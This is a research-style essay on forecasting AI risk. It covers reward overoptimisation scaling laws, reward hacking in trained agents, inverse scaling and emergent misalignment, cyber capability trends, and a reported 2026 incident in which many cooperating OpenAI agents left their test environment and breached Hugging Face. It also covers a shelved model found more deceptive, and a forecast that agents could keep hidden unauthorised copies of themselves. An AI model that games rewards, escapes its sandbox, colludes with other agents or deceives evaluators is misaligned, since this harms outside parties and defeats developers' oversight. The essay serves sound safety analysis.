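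Jones and colleagues then used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions that tell the model what job it has. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one. There, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

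This is a true forecast from an existing theory, and it outperforms both the bell curve and the common practice of counting failures. But it covers only one of the four factors. The model stays the same, and the larger set of queries comes from the same source as the smaller one and is at most a thousand times its size. Attackers who learn from their failures would change the kind of query, and a new model would need a new test.

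### When more optimisation makes a model worse

A developer can also change a model's tendencies by accident while trying to improve them. To train a model on human preferences, developers often use a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. Because its predictions are imperfect, if the developer selects too hard for a high predicted score, the answers eventually get worse by the standard people care about.

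Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and used its verdicts to train smaller ones. The large model's score is the "true" reward and a small model's score is the proxy. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The amount of selection is

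d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

which is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The true reward, compared with no selection, follows

R = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly that rise slows with further selection. The true reward peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, it has fallen back to its starting value.

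With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers:

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

A straight line through the first two rewards, with n on a logarithmic axis, predicts a reward of 1.94 for 60,000 answers and no decline at any point. A better line to extend is the reward divided by d. The formula gives this as α − βd, which is linear in d, so the first two rows are enough to calculate the peak if the measurements are exact.

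Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still fitted. They rightly call this a true advance prediction. The extension was smaller than the range of n suggests, because a sixtyfold increase in n raises d, the variable in the formula, by only 30%.

Random errors in the proxy would explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the predicted one, but not why it eventually falls. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow bell curves, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, the model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. They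 did not measure this cause separately. Even so, α and β change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer can estimate the peak for a size not yet tried.

For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula is R = d(α − β·ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also describes methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent R from declining after the peak.

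*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) comes closer to a mechanism by deriving a safe amount of optimisation from the amount of preference data. In the paper's model, a developer should let d² grow only as the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, and the best achievable gain grows as the square root of that logarithm. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million therefore doubles the safe d² but raises the best gain by only about 41%. In experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, the predicted relation explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Developers can count comparisons before they start optimising, so forecasters can use the relation in advance.

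All these studies use an artificial judge or a limited stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model, and they advise caution in extrapolating.

### Sudden reward hacking

Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, though they compared only two sizes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found the opposite in a different setting. They used nine flawed rewards to train agents to control traffic, respond to an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play a video game. With five of these rewards, more capable agents scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one, which is called reward hacking. In four of the five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain agent size.

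In one task, agents controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small agents learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones stopped the car before it reached the motorway so that the others didn't have to slow down. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows all eleven to 50 kilometres an hour, the average speed is 50. If the waiting car stays put and the others drive at 60, the average is 54.5, so the reward is higher even though one car never arrives.

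Someone who had thought of this strategy could have calculated its reward before training any agent, and so known that a capable enough agent might adopt it. The calculation wouldn't have shown at what size an agent would find the strategy, and neither would the smaller agents' scores, because those agents were improving at a different strategy. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends is not enough to catch every case. A proxy's match with the true goal so far is not reassuring either, since the two were strongly correlated in most of these experiments.

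*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) examines when a developer could rule out reward hacking. It defines a proxy as unhackable if improving the proxy can never make the true reward worse. Aouad and colleagues note that this condition is so strict that any useful proxy meeting it must rank all possible behaviours in the same order as the true reward. For most real tasks, then, the theory can show that hacking is possible but can't predict when it will happen. Pan and colleagues instead proposed comparing each new agent's behaviour with that of a trusted one and looking for anomalies. This detects a change after it happens in training, ideally before anyone uses the agent.

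### Trends that reverse

Some behaviour gets steadily worse as models grow, but the trend can reverse at larger scales. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collected 11 tasks of this kind through a public contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and Tay, 2022) tested the same tasks on models with up to five times as much training compute. Performance still got worse throughout on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved. Extending the downward line would have predicted the wrong direction on most of the tasks.

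Hindsight Neglect, a task about sound and unsound bets, shows why scores can fall before they rise as models become more capable. Earlier models' scores on it declined until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the worked examples contain only sound bets that won and unsound bets that lost, while the test question is about a sound bet that lost or an unsound bet that won. A model that guesses scores 50%, one that learns the shortcut "winning bets are good" scores 0%, and one that understands the question scores 100%.

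Anyone who knew how the examples had been chosen could have predicted that scores would fall. In principle, they could also have predicted that scores would recover once a model was good enough at reasoning, but not how large that model would have to be. Nor could they have predicted that models would begin to score below chance at around 10^22 operations, a figure known only from the results.

Reversals in the other direction, from good performance to bad, are more worrying for safety. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) points out that a model may do well on a test at one size but surprisingly badly at a larger one, and that the same could happen later in a single training run. Passing a safety test early would then give false reassurance. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 benchmark problems, between 4% and 11% of each benchmark, on which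 models with at most 10 billion parameters beat larger ones by an average of 28 percentage points. That average is exaggerated because it covers only problems on which the small models did better, but the result shows that a rising total score can hide many declines.

### Misalignment from narrow training

Developers had even less warning of emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models finetuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to innocent questions unrelated to code, while models finetuned on comparable harmless data did not. Edward Turner and colleagues then reported a sharp change inside a model during this kind of training. The change resembled the sudden formation of a circuit, which raised the hope that developers could watch for such changes.

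Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a sharp internal change during training could warn of misalignment. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment found in earlier work, but the sharp change appeared only in the first round. Over the whole of training it did not reliably accompany misaligned behaviour, so an alarm based on it would have been unreliable.

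Rao and colleagues also found that answer length, a superficial feature of the data, could mislead researchers. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment almost immediately, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

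The scoring may make the onset look sharper than it is. Another language model rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30. If ratings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5, a drop in the average from 40 to 25 raises the share of answers below 30 from 2% to 84%. The researchers also scored only every 25th snapshot saved during training, so a gradual change between two scored snapshots would look instantaneous.

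No one had used a mechanism to predict emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues found it. Later researchers traced it to features inside the model that resemble a "toxic persona", and showed that these features help predict which models will become misaligned. Those features may make it possible to forecast misalignment in the next training run, but researchers identified them only after the behaviour had been discovered.

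### The measured trend in cyber ability

Ability is easier to track than behaviour, and cyberattack is the dangerous ability with the best public record. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of security tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trend lines.

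Shortening the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Leaving out any single model keeps the revised estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research with a similar pattern, in which capabilities doubled every 9.8 months when measured from 2019 and every 5.7 months when measured from 2024. METR's software tasks show an acceleration at about the same time, so the likely cause is general progress, including the arrival of reasoning models, rather than something specific to security.

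AISI could not tell whether the two newest models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its test was also close to its limit, because it contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours, and Mythos completed all six every time. AISI had capped how much text a model could use because, without the cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

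Models soon solved harder tests too. AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into by completing a long chain of steps. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models had solved its hardest range, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved, in every completed run. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, treats the result as a break with what came before.

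A range can exaggerate a jump in ability because it is an all-or-nothing test of many steps. On one of AISI's earlier ranges, which has 32 steps, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish 3% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% would finish 72% of the time. Irregular compared Sol and Astra on challenges of graded difficulty and found that success rose two- to fivefold, while neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. That is a very large improvement for one new model, but much less abrupt than a change from never finishing a range to always finishing it.

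Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the simulated network, that a set-up error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had turned off its cyber safeguards. The result therefore measures c but provides little evidence about s. It also affects N, because the quickest run cost only about $50, and at that price an attacker could make a hundred attempts for about $5,000.

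### Two events of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models trying to do well on a test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind the company has found from its models, and attributes it mainly to a highly capable research model used only inside the company. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

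A month earlier, the cyber security agencies of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that AI could carry out attacks within months, as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports. They were right about ability and timing, but they were concerned about hostile states, not a developer's own models during a test. Toner (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that such an event was bound to happen, but she published this after it had happened.

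Cotra helped investigate the incident for METR and Redwood Research, and wrote that it was far more severe than she had expected. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had cooperated, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Six months earlier, the typical known case of reward hacking involved one agent cheating on its own test. Cotra says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the incident might be the clearest warning anyone ever gets.

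The four factors together help explain why the Hugging Face incident was a surprise. Cyber ability had been rising on a measured trend, researchers had known about reward hacking for years, and OpenAI was running large numbers of agents at once. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses causes including reward hacking, difficult tasks with no safe way to give up, and the coverage of safeguards in internal tests. Each had a known mechanism, but the list dates from August, after the incident. A forecaster would have had to combine the factors in advance and also foresee that the agents would cooperate, for which no trend existed.

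Cotra has since made a testable forecast that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden, unauthorised copy of themselves running inside an AI company. The forecast is about what agents could do, and does not imply that any will try.

Dangerous tendencies can weaken or worsen within months, as they did across OpenAI's next models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident, and restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August under stricter requirements. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had fewer serious flags than its predecessor. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the following model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive and worse at staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI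 released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Extrapolating from the first two models' flags would have predicted further improvement. OpenAI found the setback, which no one had forecast, by testing the model before release.

### Setting a threshold early enough

Developers' safety policies commonly name a level of ability at which stronger protections must be in place. To be useful, the alarm has to go off well before that level. If ability doubles every T months, and the developer needs L months to notice and respond, the alarm should be set at

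trigger = danger level / (J·2^(L/T))

where J allows for a jump between one model and the next. Suppose the danger begins at a 40-hour time horizon, the developer tests every three months, and new protections take six months to build, so L is 9.

| Assumption | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months, no jump | 18 hours |
| Doubling every 4.7 months, no jump | 11 hours |
| Doubling every 4.7 months, threefold jump | 3.5 hours |

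Todd estimated a roughly threefold jump for Claude Mythos Preview. A developer who relied on AISI's November estimate would have set the trigger five times too high for the last case. But if no jump comes, the lowest trigger goes off about seven months early, and the developer pays for protections before they are needed.

A developer's declaration that a model has crossed a risk threshold can come after the harm. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the July incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability. Alex Goryachev quotes OpenAI's statement, made when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, that the model meets its Critical threshold. A check made only at release would also have missed the model mainly responsible for the July incident, because that model was for internal use. OpenAI now requires models to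 pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them. Even an early check needs a clear measurement, which Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research still lacks.

The trigger formula works for ability because ability follows a trend. Tendencies have no comparable trend, so a developer has to measure them again in every model and limit use until the measurements are good enough. The exposure calculation can set that limit. If an event has probability p per task, keeping the chance of at least one event below a small value r means running fewer than about r/p tasks. For an event that occurs once in a billion tasks, keeping that chance below 1% allows about ten million tasks. Jones and colleagues suggest updating such estimates during deployment by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecasting how much longer use can safely continue.
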